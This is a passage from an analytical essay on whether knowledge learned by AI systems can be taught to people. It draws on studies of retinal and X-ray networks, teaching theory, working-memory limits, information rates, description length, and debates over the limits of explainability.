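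The ophthalmologists improved by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect for a quarter of an hour of training. If the standard deviation is that of their scores before training, they gained about 17 percentage points and reached roughly 69%. Accuracy at picking the man's eye from a pair measures the same thing as the AUC, so their scores can be compared, at least loosely, with those of Delavari and colleagues' own network, which had an AUC of 0.66 on one set of photographs and 0.73 on another. The ophthalmologists therefore seem to have caught up with the network they learned from, but that network was weak, and they remained far below 0.93 or 0.97.

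Everyone in the experiment received the whole lesson, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the descriptions and how much from the practice pairs. It is also uncertain whether the network relied on the five differences, because Delavari and colleagues used the images only as a source of ideas, which they then tested on real eyes. The ophthalmologists may have learned true facts about retinas that the network inspired, without learning what the network itself does.

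Measurements that doctors already know how to make also explain only part of how neural networks judge sex from photographs of the retina. According to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a formula combining features such as vessel angles, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it reached an AUC of 0.78 for young adults. The best networks evidently use something more. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* describes the features behind their predictions as still elusive, even after researchers looked for them with heat maps and measurements.

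### Race from X-rays

A harder case comes from *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, in which Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays, the networks reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, and the chest X-ray networks also did well on images from hospitals they had not trained on. Radiologists generally believed the task was almost impossible.

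Gichoya and colleagues tried to find out how the networks did it. They ruled out body-mass index, which alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses, which gave at most 0.61. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which show bone, made little difference. In most cases a network did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it. Some networks still did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. The team could not isolate any feature or region that explained the performance.

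This case supports the claim better than the retina case does, because the researchers found nothing they could write down as instructions. The filtered images also suggest that part of the signal may be too faint for human eyes. If so, no amount of practice would let people see it, although software might make it visible by increasing the contrast.

But the study does not test premise 4, because Gichoya and colleagues experimented on networks and did not try to teach radiologists. Radiologists' inability to do a task they were never trained for is poor evidence that they couldn't learn it. Ophthalmologists were also guessing until they had a 15-minute lesson. A proper test would show radiologists thousands of labelled X-rays, whether or not anyone could explain the labels, and then check their accuracy on new ones.

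### How many examples does a rule need?

*On the Complexity of Teaching* (1995), by the computer scientists Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns, analyzes mathematically how many examples a helpful teacher needs to convey a rule. The learner starts with a list of possible rules, and the teacher shows items with the correct label on each. The learner crosses out every rule that disagrees with a label. The *teaching dimension* of a rule is the smallest number of labelled examples that leaves it as the only one on the list. The teaching dimension of the whole list is that of the rule that needs the most examples.

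Suppose an exam is marked in whole numbers from 0 to 100, and a learner knows there is a pass mark but not what it is. If the pass mark is 60, a teacher can convey it with two examples, 59 fails and 60 passes, because together they rule out every other pass mark. Two examples would still be enough if marks went up to a million. Without a teacher, a learner who asked whether particular marks passed would need about 7 questions to find the pass mark on the first exam and about 20 on the second.

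Now suppose that a teacher has picked some of 30 pupils for a play on a whim. Any group is possible, so there are 2³⁰ possible lists, or about a billion. Each example tells the learner whether one pupil is in the play. After 29 examples, two lists are still possible, one with the last pupil and one without, so the learner needs all 30. In general, learning an arbitrary choice from *n* items takes *n* examples. By then the teacher has read out the whole list and no new cases remain on which the learner could do better, so nothing has been transmitted in the sense used here.

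A rule can be easy to teach even if it is one of a billion possibilities. Suppose a lamp has 100 switches and lights only when three particular switches are on, regardless of the others. The learner knows that some set of switches must be on but not which ones, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules. The teacher can identify the right one with four examples. First, she turns on only the three switches, and the lamp lights, which shows that no others are needed. Then she turns on every switch except one of the three, and the lamp stays dark, which shows that the missing switch is needed. She does the same for the other two.

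Words sometimes teach far more efficiently than examples. Suppose a learner has 50 keys and knows that at most one opens a certain door. The teacher can show that a particular key works with one example, but to show that none works, she has to try all 50. With words, she could just say "none of them."

The teaching dimension assumes a learner who never forgets an example and draws every conclusion that follows from it. People forget examples and miss conclusions. Biederman and Shiffrar mention that people have extreme difficulty learning visual rules that combine two independent features, such as the number of wheels on a tank and the shape of its hatch cover. A perfect learner would need only a few examples to learn such rules.

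Even so, the pass mark and the play show why examples worked in the earlier cases. Examples are efficient when the learner already has most of the structure and only has to find out which of a few familiar possibilities is right. The Glasgow physicists already shared their Russian colleague's training in physics and needed to learn only his way of doing one experiment. Novices looking at chicks could already tell round shapes from pointed ones, and they scored above chance before the instruction, mostly because they guessed that a prominent bead meant a male. They only had to learn where to look and what to compare.

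A machine may use a rule that the learner hasn't considered. If a network recognises race in X-rays from thousands of faint differences in texture, a person looking for a shape or a bright patch could see hundreds of labelled images and rule out every possibility he had thought of. He would then have to learn to see new kinds of features, which takes many more examples.

People can, however, study many examples. Someone working at a chick sexer's pace of a million birds a year could view the 1.78 million images that trained the best-known retinal network in less than two years. The ophthalmologists in Delavari and colleagues' experiment had only 50 practice pairs.

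## How much can a person hold in mind, and how far does practice raise the limit?

If a machine judged X-rays by thousands of faint differences, a person who could see all of them would still find it hard to learn from the machine, because they would have to consider the differences together and people can think about only a few things at once. If the size of working memory is fixed, it seems to limit what anyone could explain to a human. That limit would be the most natural support for the second half of premise 3, that a full statement of the machine's knowledge would be too large to take in.

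### Seven items, or about four

The famous figure of seven comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), which collected experiments on identifying or remembering things and repeatedly found limits close to seven. In one experiment, listeners heard single tones and had to identify each by its assigned number. They never confused two or three tones, but with five or more they often made mistakes. However many tones the experimenter used, listeners could reliably sort them into only about six pitches.

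In another experiment, people heard a list at one item a second and repeated it back. They managed about nine binary digits (noughts and ones), or about five short English words. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a binary digit contains one bit and a word drawn from a list of 1,000 contains about ten. People can repeat about seven decimal digits, or 23 bits, so if memory held a fixed number of bits, they could repeat only two or three words. Miller concluded that the limit applies to the number of items, which he called chunks, almost regardless of how much information each contains. He suspected that the number seven recurred only by coincidence.

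Seven is also too high, because people in these experiments repeat the list under their breath and group the items as they go. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) reviewed experiments that made this difficult, for example by having people say one word over and over while the list played. The limit was then three to five chunks, averaging about four. According to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people who could not rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether the chunks were single words or well-learned pairs of words.

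Cowan illustrates a chunk with the letters *fbicbsibmirs*. Twelve letters are too many for almost anyone to hold in mind, but an American may notice FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS and have only four things to remember.

Psychologists still argue about what the limit consists of. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* lists memory spans of about eight digits, six words, four or five colours, and one or two shaded cubes. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes one theory in which people have no fixed number of slots and can hold many items, but remember each less precisely as they add more. Whether or not the number of slots is fixed, a person can hold only a few things clearly at once.

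### Things that depend on each other

Reasoning about several things is harder than remembering them, because the effect of each may depend on the others. Suppose a fertiliser helps plants on clay but not on sand. Fertiliser and soil then interact. If the soil makes this difference only in dry years, the interaction includes a third factor, rainfall.

In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people who were used to reading statistical graphs to interpret interactions shown in bar charts. Participants coped well with up to three factors. They were slower and less accurate with four, and did no better than chance with five.

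Perception has a similar weakness. Miller describes an experiment using tones that differed in six ways, including pitch, loudness and duration, with five possible values for each. Of the 15,625 possible tones, listeners could reliably distinguish only about 150 kinds. Miller concluded that adding features lets people tell more things apart in total but makes them less accurate about each feature. A person would therefore have great difficulty with a rule that requires fine judgements of many features at once.

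### What practice changes

Practice can make the chunks bigger. In Miller's example, a man learning to receive Morse code at first hears every dot and dash as a separate item. Later he hears letters, then words, and eventually whole phrases.

Sidney Smith tried this deliberately with binary digits. He taught people to group the digits and give each group a name, so that 110 became 6 and 001 became 1. A row of 18 digits then becomes a much shorter list:

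| Grouping | What the person has to hold | Items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 18 |
| Pairs | 1 2 2 3 0 1 3 3 0 | 9 |
| Threes | 3 2 6 1 7 4 | 6 |

After five or ten minutes of study, the volunteers remembered more digits than before, but fewer than Smith had expected. They were still so busy translating one group that they missed part of the next. Smith then drilled himself until the translation was almost automatic, and he could repeat about 40 binary digits without a mistake.

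Chess players build their chunks over years. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild each position from memory. The master placed about 16 of some 25 pieces correctly, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the others. Chase and Simon inferred that he recognised familiar groups, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and held each one as a chunk, rather than having a better memory in general.

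Fernand Gobet and Simon later corrected this account in two ways. In *Recall of Rapidly Presented Random Chess Positions Is a Function of Skill* (1996), they pooled earlier experiments and found that strong players remember scrambled positions slightly better than weaker players, probably because even a scrambled board contains a few familiar groups by chance. In *Expert Chess Memory* (1998), they had players rebuild positions on a computer screen and found that masters' chunks were much larger than Chase and Simon had thought. In the original experiment, players could pick up only a handful of real pieces at a time, and the pauses between handfuls made the chunks look small.

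*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student with an ordinary memory who could at first repeat about seven random digits. After about 230 hours of practice over 20 months, he could repeat 79. He was a keen runner and remembered most groups of three or four digits as race times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He then arranged these groups into larger groups. But his skill did not carry over to letters, of which he could repeat only about six.

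So 230 hours of practice left the student's working memory about as small as before. He had instead gained a large stock of patterns in long-term memory and a quick way of using them, and both worked only for digits.

### Does the limit apply to an explanation or to each step?

One could argue that working memory limits every explanation, since the student never escaped its limit. Whatever the topic, a person can hold about four things in mind at a time. Zheng and Meister (2024) note in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, drawing on the psychology of chess, that even grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. If a machine's judgement depends on 40 things at once, it seems nobody could follow it.

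The other reading is that the limit applies only to each step, because a chunk can contain other chunks. *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory* (Linhares, Chada and Aranha, 2011) gives the example of writing, where strokes make up letters, letters make up words, and so on up to paragraphs. Miller thought that grouping things lets people "break (or at least stretch)" the limit.

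Mathematics depends on nesting of this kind. Here is a definition built from earlier ones:

- One whole number *divides* another if it goes into it with nothing left over.
- A *prime* is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and the number itself divide.
- A *power of two* is a number you can reach by starting from 1 and doubling.
- A *Mersenne prime* is a prime that is one less than a power of two.

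The reader has to combine only two or three ideas in each line. Without the earlier definitions, the last line would have to describe a whole number above 1 that is one less than a number you can reach by doubling from 1, and that only 1 and itself divide evenly. Most people have to read that twice. Once "Mersenne prime" is a single idea, it can be used in a larger statement. If you multiply any Mersenne prime by the next number up and halve the result, you always get a number that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. For example, 7 gives 7 × 8 / 2 = 28, which is 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14. Euclid proved this over 2,000 years ago, and a reader can follow the statement without thinking about doubling or remainders.

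Nesting small chunks inside larger ones can organize a large amount of material. If every chunk contains four smaller ones, ten levels cover 4¹⁰, or about a million, items at the bottom. But a person has to learn the chunks, and if they are all different, there are about 350,000 of them. At ten minutes each, learning them would take 58,000 hours, or 28 years of full-time work. Nesting saves effort when the same chunks recur, as words do in a language. Otherwise, the difficulty shifts from holding the material in working memory to finding the time to store it in long-term memory.

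Nesting also needs useful intermediate results. Suppose a lamp lights only when an odd number of its 20 switches are on. The effect of each switch depends on the other 19, far more than the four or five factors that defeated people in Halford's experiment. Yet a child can get the answer by going along the row and alternating between "odd" and "even" at each switch that is on, holding only the current word in mind. If the lamp's maker had instead tossed a coin to decide whether each of the million or so possible settings lit the lamp, no running result would help, and the learner would have to memorise the whole list, as with the pupils picked on a whim for a play.

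The limit on how much a person can hold in mind seems to apply only to each step in understanding something complicated, since mathematics would hardly be possible otherwise.

It also means that limited working memory cannot by itself put a machine's knowledge out of human reach. Anyone who claims that some knowledge cannot be transmitted needs an example of a skill that has no useful intermediate results or requires too many chunks to learn. Working in steps also takes time, and a fielder who had to reason that way would miss the ball. Donald Michie's term "human window" refers to the range of rules that need neither too much memory nor too much calculation.

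### What 10,000 hours of study can carry

The number of chunks a person can learn depends on how fast they take in information. Zheng and Meister estimate that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits a second in almost any task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this figure measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. In typing, for example, it counts which key a person presses but not how hard they press it.

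An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Champions who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first look at it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so they take in 65 bits, or about 12 a second.

At 10 bits a second, 10,000 hours of study (nearly five years of full-time work) amounts to 45 megabytes. A neural network with a trillion weights, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up one terabyte if each weight is stored in 8 bits. That is over 20,000 times as much.

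A lifetime of learning does not close the gap. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in 10 bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. The network holds over 250 times that. Real people take in far less. According to *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019), a person who read two books a week from the age of 8 to 78 would finish 7,280. At 100,000 words a book and one bit a character, that comes to about 450 megabytes.

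The brain seems to have plenty of storage space, and the bottleneck is getting information into it. Zheng and Meister multiply its roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, by 5 bits each and get about 50 terabytes, or 50 times as much as the network.

### How firm is the 10-bit figure?

Zheng and Meister's own table covers rates from about 5 to 50 bits a second, and the choice matters for a student, who mostly reads and listens:

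| Activity | Bits per second | Carried in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 | 22 MB |
| Typing English | 10 | 45 MB |
| Listening to English | 13 | 59 MB |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 18 | 80 MB |
| Reading English | 28–45 | 126–203 MB |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 | 135–225 MB |

Another estimate, in *Discrete scaling and criticality in a chain of adaptive excitable integrators* (2022), puts attention and cognitive control at about 50 bits a second, with a range of roughly 2 to 100. Even at 100, the network would hold more than 2,000 times as much information as a person could take in over 10,000 hours. These rates mostly leave out forgetting, which lowers the total a person retains.

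A more serious doubt is that the finding may not cover what people learn without noticing. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called it airtight for conscious tasks but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). This matters for premise 4 because people learn much from examples and practice without noticing. Zheng and Meister also leave out activities such as dancing, for which they think a rate would be hard to define.

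They do answer the objection for vision. Experimenters raised kittens among vertical stripes, so that they saw only lines within about 20 degrees of upright, and the wiring of their visual cortex changed. But narrowing the possible angles from 180 degrees to 40 takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. A large exposure can therefore teach very little, but unconscious learning is not always so limited, since a chick sexer who has learned dozens of rare types has surely taken in more than two bits.

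### Why the network's size proves so little

The comparison's larger weakness is its figure for the machine. A trillion weights can hold at most 8 × 10¹² bits, but any one skill may need only a tiny part of that, since a language model's weights also cover things like recipes and Portuguese grammar. If a skill used one part in a thousand, that would still be a gigabyte, over 20 times what a student could take in over 10,000 hours. If it used one part in 100,000, that would be 10 megabytes, which a student could take in within about 2,200 hours. The comparison doesn't show which fraction is closer to the truth.

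Counting weights also overstates how much a learner has to take in. By the same method, a grandmaster's brain holds up to 50 terabytes, over a million times what a pupil could take in during 10,000 hours of lessons. Yet grandmasters have trained pupils who went on to beat them, and those pupils didn't need a copy of their teacher's synapses. Zheng and Meister conclude that the brain can store about 10,000 times more than it ever needs to.

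A lesson also doesn't have to contain everything the pupil ends up knowing. English text carries only about one bit per character because readers can mostly predict the next letter from what they already know. "Check whether the knight can reach f5" is about 40 bits, but a strong player who hears it can draw on years of experience with knights on that square. A teacher who knows which chunks a pupil already has can convey a lot in few bits.

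To show that a skill is too large to teach, you would need to know its description length, which is the size of the shortest program that reproduces it exactly, or at least the length of the shortest statement that would serve a human learner nearly as well. The number of weights in a model gives only an upper limit on either.

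## Does every competence have a short description?

The description length of a sequence, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. A row of a million zeros has a tiny description length, because a short program can print a zero a million times. A row of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a description length of about a million bits, because no program that reproduces it is much shorter than a list of the tosses.

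The description length depends on the programming language. A program written in one language can run in another if a translator is added, so the two description lengths differ by at most the length of the translator. This difference is small between computer languages but may be large between people, because what a learner already knows works like part of the language.

### Most rules have no short statement

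There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits. To shorten one by more than *c* bits, you need a program of fewer than *n* − *c* bits that prints it. There are only 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ − 1 programs that short, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2ᶜ can be shortened by more than *c* bits. For example, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than 20.

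The same argument covers rules, because a yes-or-no rule is a string with one bit for each possible case. A rule that depends on the answers to 30 yes-or-no questions has 2³⁰ possible cases, so it is a string of about 1.07 billion bits. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits a second, a student takes in 360 million bits in 10,000 hours. Fewer than one in 2⁷⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ of the possible rules could be described in that many bits.

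This doesn't prove the second half of premise 3, because almost all of these rules are lists of arbitrary answers, like the list of pupils picked on a whim for a play. No machine could learn them from examples either, because the answers it had seen wouldn't help it predict the rest. A network that plays well in chess positions it has never seen must be using some regularity, and regularities make short descriptions possible. The network is already a very compressed description. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, and a network with a trillion 8-bit weights would give an answer for every one of them using 8 × 10¹² bits.

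Training can also compress a network further. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an effect called grokking, in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then suddenly starts to get new cases right. Estimates of its description length typically fall at the same time, as if a general rule had replaced the memorised examples. Researchers have mostly studied grokking in small artificial tasks such as clock arithmetic, so it is only weak evidence about chess or medicine.

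Nobody can settle the question by measuring description length directly, because no program can calculate the length of the shortest description of every string. Suppose one could. Then a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, find the first whose shortest description exceeds a billion bits, and print it. But that program would itself be a short description of the string, which is a contradiction. Finding a short description of a skill therefore proves that one exists, but no general method can prove that a long description has no shorter equivalent.

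### A huge table with a tiny description

The chess ending of king and two bishops against king and knight has about 250 million positions, counting mirror images once. A table that records only whether the bishops can win each position takes about 250 million bits. At 10 bits a second, a person would need about 7,000 hours to take it in.

Yet a short program can generate the whole table by working backwards from checkmate, as for any endgame database. The table's description length is therefore small: a few pages of code, or perhaps 100,000 bits, which would take about three hours to read. But nobody knew a short rule for playing the ending, and experts who studied the table struggled to find one. The program doesn't help a player at the board, because going through the positions once by hand, at one a second, would take about eight years, and some of the wins take 66 moves.

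The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure for this in the 1980s. The logical depth of something is how long its shortest description takes to compute it. (Bennett's full definition also allows descriptions that are slightly longer than the shortest, in case one of them is much faster.) Three strings of the same size show how depth differs from length:

| String of 250 million bits | Description length | Logical depth |
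|---|---|---|
| All noughts | Tiny | Small |
| Coin tosses | About 250 million bits | Small, because the program just copies out the list |
| Wins in the bishops ending | Perhaps 100,000 bits | Apparently large |

The bishops table has a short description, unlike the coin tosses, but computing the table from that description apparently takes a long time. Someone may still find a short program that is also fast.

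Players may have a shortcut even when a table takes a lot of computing to produce. The same backwards method produces the table for king and rook against king, but beginners' books teach that ending in about a page. The player uses the rook to confine the enemy king to a smaller and smaller area until it is on the edge of the board. This technique often takes more moves than necessary, so it doesn't reproduce the table, but it wins.

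To learn a skill from a description, a person needs one that is short enough to learn and quick enough to use, which is what Michie's human window requires. A small description length is therefore not enough to make a skill teachable. For the bishops ending, the known descriptions are a short program that is far too slow for a person to run and a table that is quick to consult but far too long to learn.

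### Chess on boards of any size

One result in computer science seems to show that chess has no good shortcut. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess, generalized to boards of any size, is EXPTIME-complete. This means it is at least as hard as every other problem that a computer can solve in a time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Some of those problems provably need exponential time, so generalized chess does too.

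This rules out a theory of chess like the one for Nim, a game in which players take counters from heaps. In Nim, a little binary arithmetic gives a perfect move for heaps of any size. Any method that does the same for chess on boards of every size must have a running time that grows exponentially with the size of the board.

But the theorem is about how the difficulty of perfect play grows with the size of the board, and the ordinary chessboard has a fixed size. It has a finite number of positions, so in principle players could look up the perfect move for each one in a table, and the theorem doesn't exclude a much shorter rule. The proof also uses specially constructed positions on huge boards and omits the rule that lets players claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. Finally, the theorem covers only perfect play, and a program can beat every human without playing perfectly.

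Such theorems reveal little about small boards. Computer scientists believe that no fast method plays the board game Hex perfectly on boards of every size, yet Jing Yang, Simon Liao and Mirek Pawlak wrote out a complete winning strategy for the 7-by-7 board, using small patterns that recur across it.

### How much accuracy does a size limit cost?

A learner may not need an exact description. If some mistakes are acceptable, a shorter one may do, and for arbitrary rules information theory gives the exact exchange rate. An explanation that is wrong in a share *e* of cases needs at least 1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*) bits per case. For the typical rule that depends on 30 yes-or-no questions, this comes to:

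| Mistakes allowed | Share of the full list needed | Study time at 10 bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 30,000 hours |
| 5% | 71% | 21,000 hours |
| 10% | 53% | 16,000 hours |
| 25% | 19% | 5,600 hours |
| 40% | 3% | 870 hours |

Arbitrary rules are impractical to teach even approximately, since a student would have to study for 870 hours to be right 60% of the time, when guessing gives 50%.

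Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, tries to turn this kind of reasoning into a general theory of explaining AI systems. Rao treats a system as a function *f* from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function *g* that can be described in at most *k* bits, where *k* stands for what a person can take in. The error is how much the outputs of *g* differ from those of *f*, on average or in the worst case.

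The central theorem is that if *g* has a shorter description than *f*, the two must disagree on at least one input. Otherwise, the program for *g* would also compute *f*, so *f* would have an equally short description. The theorem is nearly true by definition, and a single disagreement among 10⁴⁰ chess positions would satisfy it.

Rao then claims that for arbitrary yes-or-no rules, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full list of answers is wrong in at least a quarter of cases. This can't be right, because an explanation that lists 90% of the answers and guesses the rest is wrong in only about 5% of cases. The counting in Rao's proof works only for explanations shorter than about 18% of the full list, which is consistent with the 19% in the table above.

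Rao approximates smooth rules, where a small change in the input changes the output only slightly, by dividing the range of possible inputs into boxes and giving one answer for each box. If accuracy requires ten slices per input, this method uses 100 boxes for a rule with two inputs and 10²⁰ for a rule with 20. That many boxes are always enough. Another of Rao's theorems says that short explanations of any smooth rule must have at least a certain amount of error. This can't be true of every smooth rule, because a rule that always gives the same answer is smooth and can be described perfectly in a few bits. Some smooth rules do need an enormous number of boxes, but the theorem doesn't show that any particular machine has learned one.

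One of Rao's results counts against the pessimistic conclusion. Real measurements tend to vary together, as height, weight and shoe size do. If a system takes in 1,000 measurements that vary in only about 10 independent ways, the number of boxes grows with an exponent of about 10 rather than 1,000. This is a more formal version of the point that the world has structure.

Rao concludes that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can understand, and negligible error together. Rao argues that a powerful enough system has a description length beyond any human limit, so any explanation people can understand must be wrong somewhere, and the error grows until it is no longer negligible. The last step doesn't follow. Suppose a system passes every exam candidate who scores 60 or more, except that it reverses its answer for a million candidates picked at random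 from a trillion. Listing the exceptions takes about 21 million bits, so the system has a large description length, but the rule "60 or more passes" is still right 999,999 times in a million.

If "negligible error" means never being wrong about anyone, Rao's conclusion holds for such a system, but then it only restates the central theorem. If the phrase means being wrong very rarely, Rao has not proved the conclusion.

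### Yampolskiy's tension

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar argument in words. He says that explanations of an advanced system's decisions become less understandable as they become more accurate, and that no non-trivial explanation can be both fully accurate and understandable. His example is a neural network that approves or refuses loans using 100 facts about each applicant. The argument goes roughly like this:

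1. An explanation that lists all 100 facts and all the network's weights is accurate but useless to the applicant, because it is just a copy of the network.
2. An explanation that names the two most important facts is understandable but inaccurate, because the other 98 also counted, and the decision could have been different without them.
3. A good explanation would therefore have to be shorter than the network and still keep everything relevant to the decision, which makes explaining a form of compression without loss.
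4. By the counting argument, some strings cannot be compressed without loss, so some decisions have no good explanation.
5. A system could restrict itself to decisions that it can explain, but then it would not always make the best decision.

Step 2 is true of some applicants and false of others. Suppose the facts add up to a score, and an applicant needs 50 points. If two facts give her 90 points and the other 98 can take away at most 30 in total, naming those two facts fully explains her approval. If dozens of small gains and losses leave her at 51, no two facts explain it. How often a short explanation works depends on how the points are spread across the facts, which can be checked.

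Step 4 has a gap common to all these arguments. The counting argument shows that most strings are incompressible, but not that any decision a trained system makes is one of them. Step 5 assumes the point in dispute, that the best decisions sometimes have no short explanation.

Yampolskiy accepts that systems for narrow tasks such as noughts and crosses are fully explainable, and places them on a spectrum that runs to superintelligent systems acting in unrestricted settings. His stronger point is that a readable explanation isn't necessarily understandable. Anyone can rewrite a neural network as a gigantic set of "if" statements, and a person could read each one without ever understanding the whole.

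Rao and Yampolskiy both measure an explanation by how well it matches the machine. But a pupil who plays chess as well as AlphaZero by a different method has lost nothing, so the test should be whether any short rule performs as well as the machine.

### Short rules that match complex models

Yampolskiy quotes the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote in 2001 that accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that 25 years of experience have shown this to be generally false. She calls a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper.

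Her group has an example close to Yampolskiy's loan network. The credit-scoring company FICO released data on borrowers' credit histories, with 23 measurements per person, for a competition to explain complex models that predict who will fail to repay a loan. The organisers thought that no readable model could be accurate enough. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that an eight-layer neural network was right about 72.2% of new cases, a large collection of decision trees about 72.3%, and a simple weighted sum called logistic regression about 73.1%. These differences are smaller than the margins of error. A computer took 8.1 seconds to find a single decision tree with only seven possible endings that was right about 72% of the time, so a person who follows the tree can predict about as accurately as the neural network.

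Their explanation starts from what Breiman called the Rashomon effect. For many data sets, a large number of very different models predict about equally well. In the FICO data, one good model relied most on an outside estimate of a person's risk and another on the number of recent credit enquiries.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) argues that when many models perform well on a problem, some of them are likely to be simple. The argument treats models as points in a space, with models that give similar answers close together, and assumes that every complex model has a simple one nearby. If the good models fill a large region of this space, many of these simple models must lie inside it and so be good too. The assumption is reasonable for decision trees, since a small tree can approximate a larger one, but the argument gives no guarantee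 in domains where the assumption fails.

Noise helps make the region large. Two people with identical credit histories can have different luck, so no model can predict every outcome. Noise makes a model's score on a sample less reliable, and complicated models then tend to fit accidents of the sample and do badly on new cases. Analysts respond by choosing from simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of those models are good. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, found this last effect in 19 datasets, where the share of good models fell as they allowed more complicated ones.

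### Does this work beyond tables of data?

Rudin says that some competences may not have a short description. Her results are for tables of measurements with noisy outcomes, such as loan defaults, reoffending and many medical risks. When she worked on predicting manhole fires in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Object recognition has hardly any noise, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair, and she accepts that enormously complex networks dominate there and in language.

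This limit matters greatly for the claim because the clearest cases of superhuman competence come from domains without noise. A chess position, for example, has a definite result with perfect play. The work on retinal photographs points the same way, since the best networks did far better than the formula built from features that doctors can measure. Those scores come from different groups of patients, and somebody may find a better formula, but the gap is much larger than in the credit data, where the scores were nearly tied.

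Noise is a reason to expect a simple model, but a task without noise can have one too. Noughts and crosses has no noise, and Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable, although 255,168 games are possible. They contrast this with Go, where nobody knows a compact way to judge a position. They think good Go depends on a long tail of rules, so that however many a player has learned, the rest would still improve his play a lot. If this conjecture is right, a pupil could keep improving without ever catching up.

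### A short recipe for a large network

Lillicrap and Kording suggest looking for the short description in the learning rule, which may be compact even if the trained network never will be. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students understand those lines well. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording propose that neuroscientists should likewise study how brains learn before trying to describe what they have learned.

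Lillicrap and Kording argue that most of what a trained network knows comes from the world, and that much of the world is a collection of particular facts. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. No general principle yields these facts, so they have to be stored one by one. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not easily shrink networks for a standard image-recognition test below about 100,000 adjustable parameters.

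At 8 bits each, 100,000 numbers come to 800,000 bits, which a person could take in over about 22 hours at 10 bits a second. Someone who somehow memorised them all would still need at least 100,000 multiplications to recognise one picture, which would take more than 11 days at ten seconds each. In this case, the time needed to use the description is a much bigger obstacle than its length.

Unlike a picture-recognition network, AlphaZero learned from its own games. All its training data came from the rules and the learning program, apart from random choices, which a computer can generate from one short starting number. In principle, then, the code, the rules and that number are enough to reproduce the trained network exactly. Like the bishops table, the network has a small description length and, as far as anyone knows, great logical depth.

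So even AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, has a short description in the strict sense, and anyone with enough computers could use it to rebuild the program. But reading that description would not improve anyone's chess. To play better, a person would need some of the shortcuts the network found during training, in a form they could use during a game.

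## Does computational irreducibility put explanations out of reach?

In principle, anyone could rebuild AlphaZero from the rules of chess and a short learning program, but only by running the whole training again. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued since the early 1980s that many processes have no shortcut to their results. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he explains that predicting such a process, which he calls computationally irreducible, takes almost as many steps of computation as the process itself. The orbit of a planet around a single star is reducible, because a formula gives the planet's position a thousand years from now without calculating the years in between.

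If a process is computationally irreducible, the only full explanation of its outcome is the whole calculation, which may be far too long for a person to follow. This would be the fixed limit needed to support the claim that some superhuman knowledge is impossible to transmit to humans.

### Two rules for a row of cells

Wolfram's favourite examples are one-dimensional cellular automata. An automaton of this kind is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, with a rule for working out the next row. In the simplest kind, a cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

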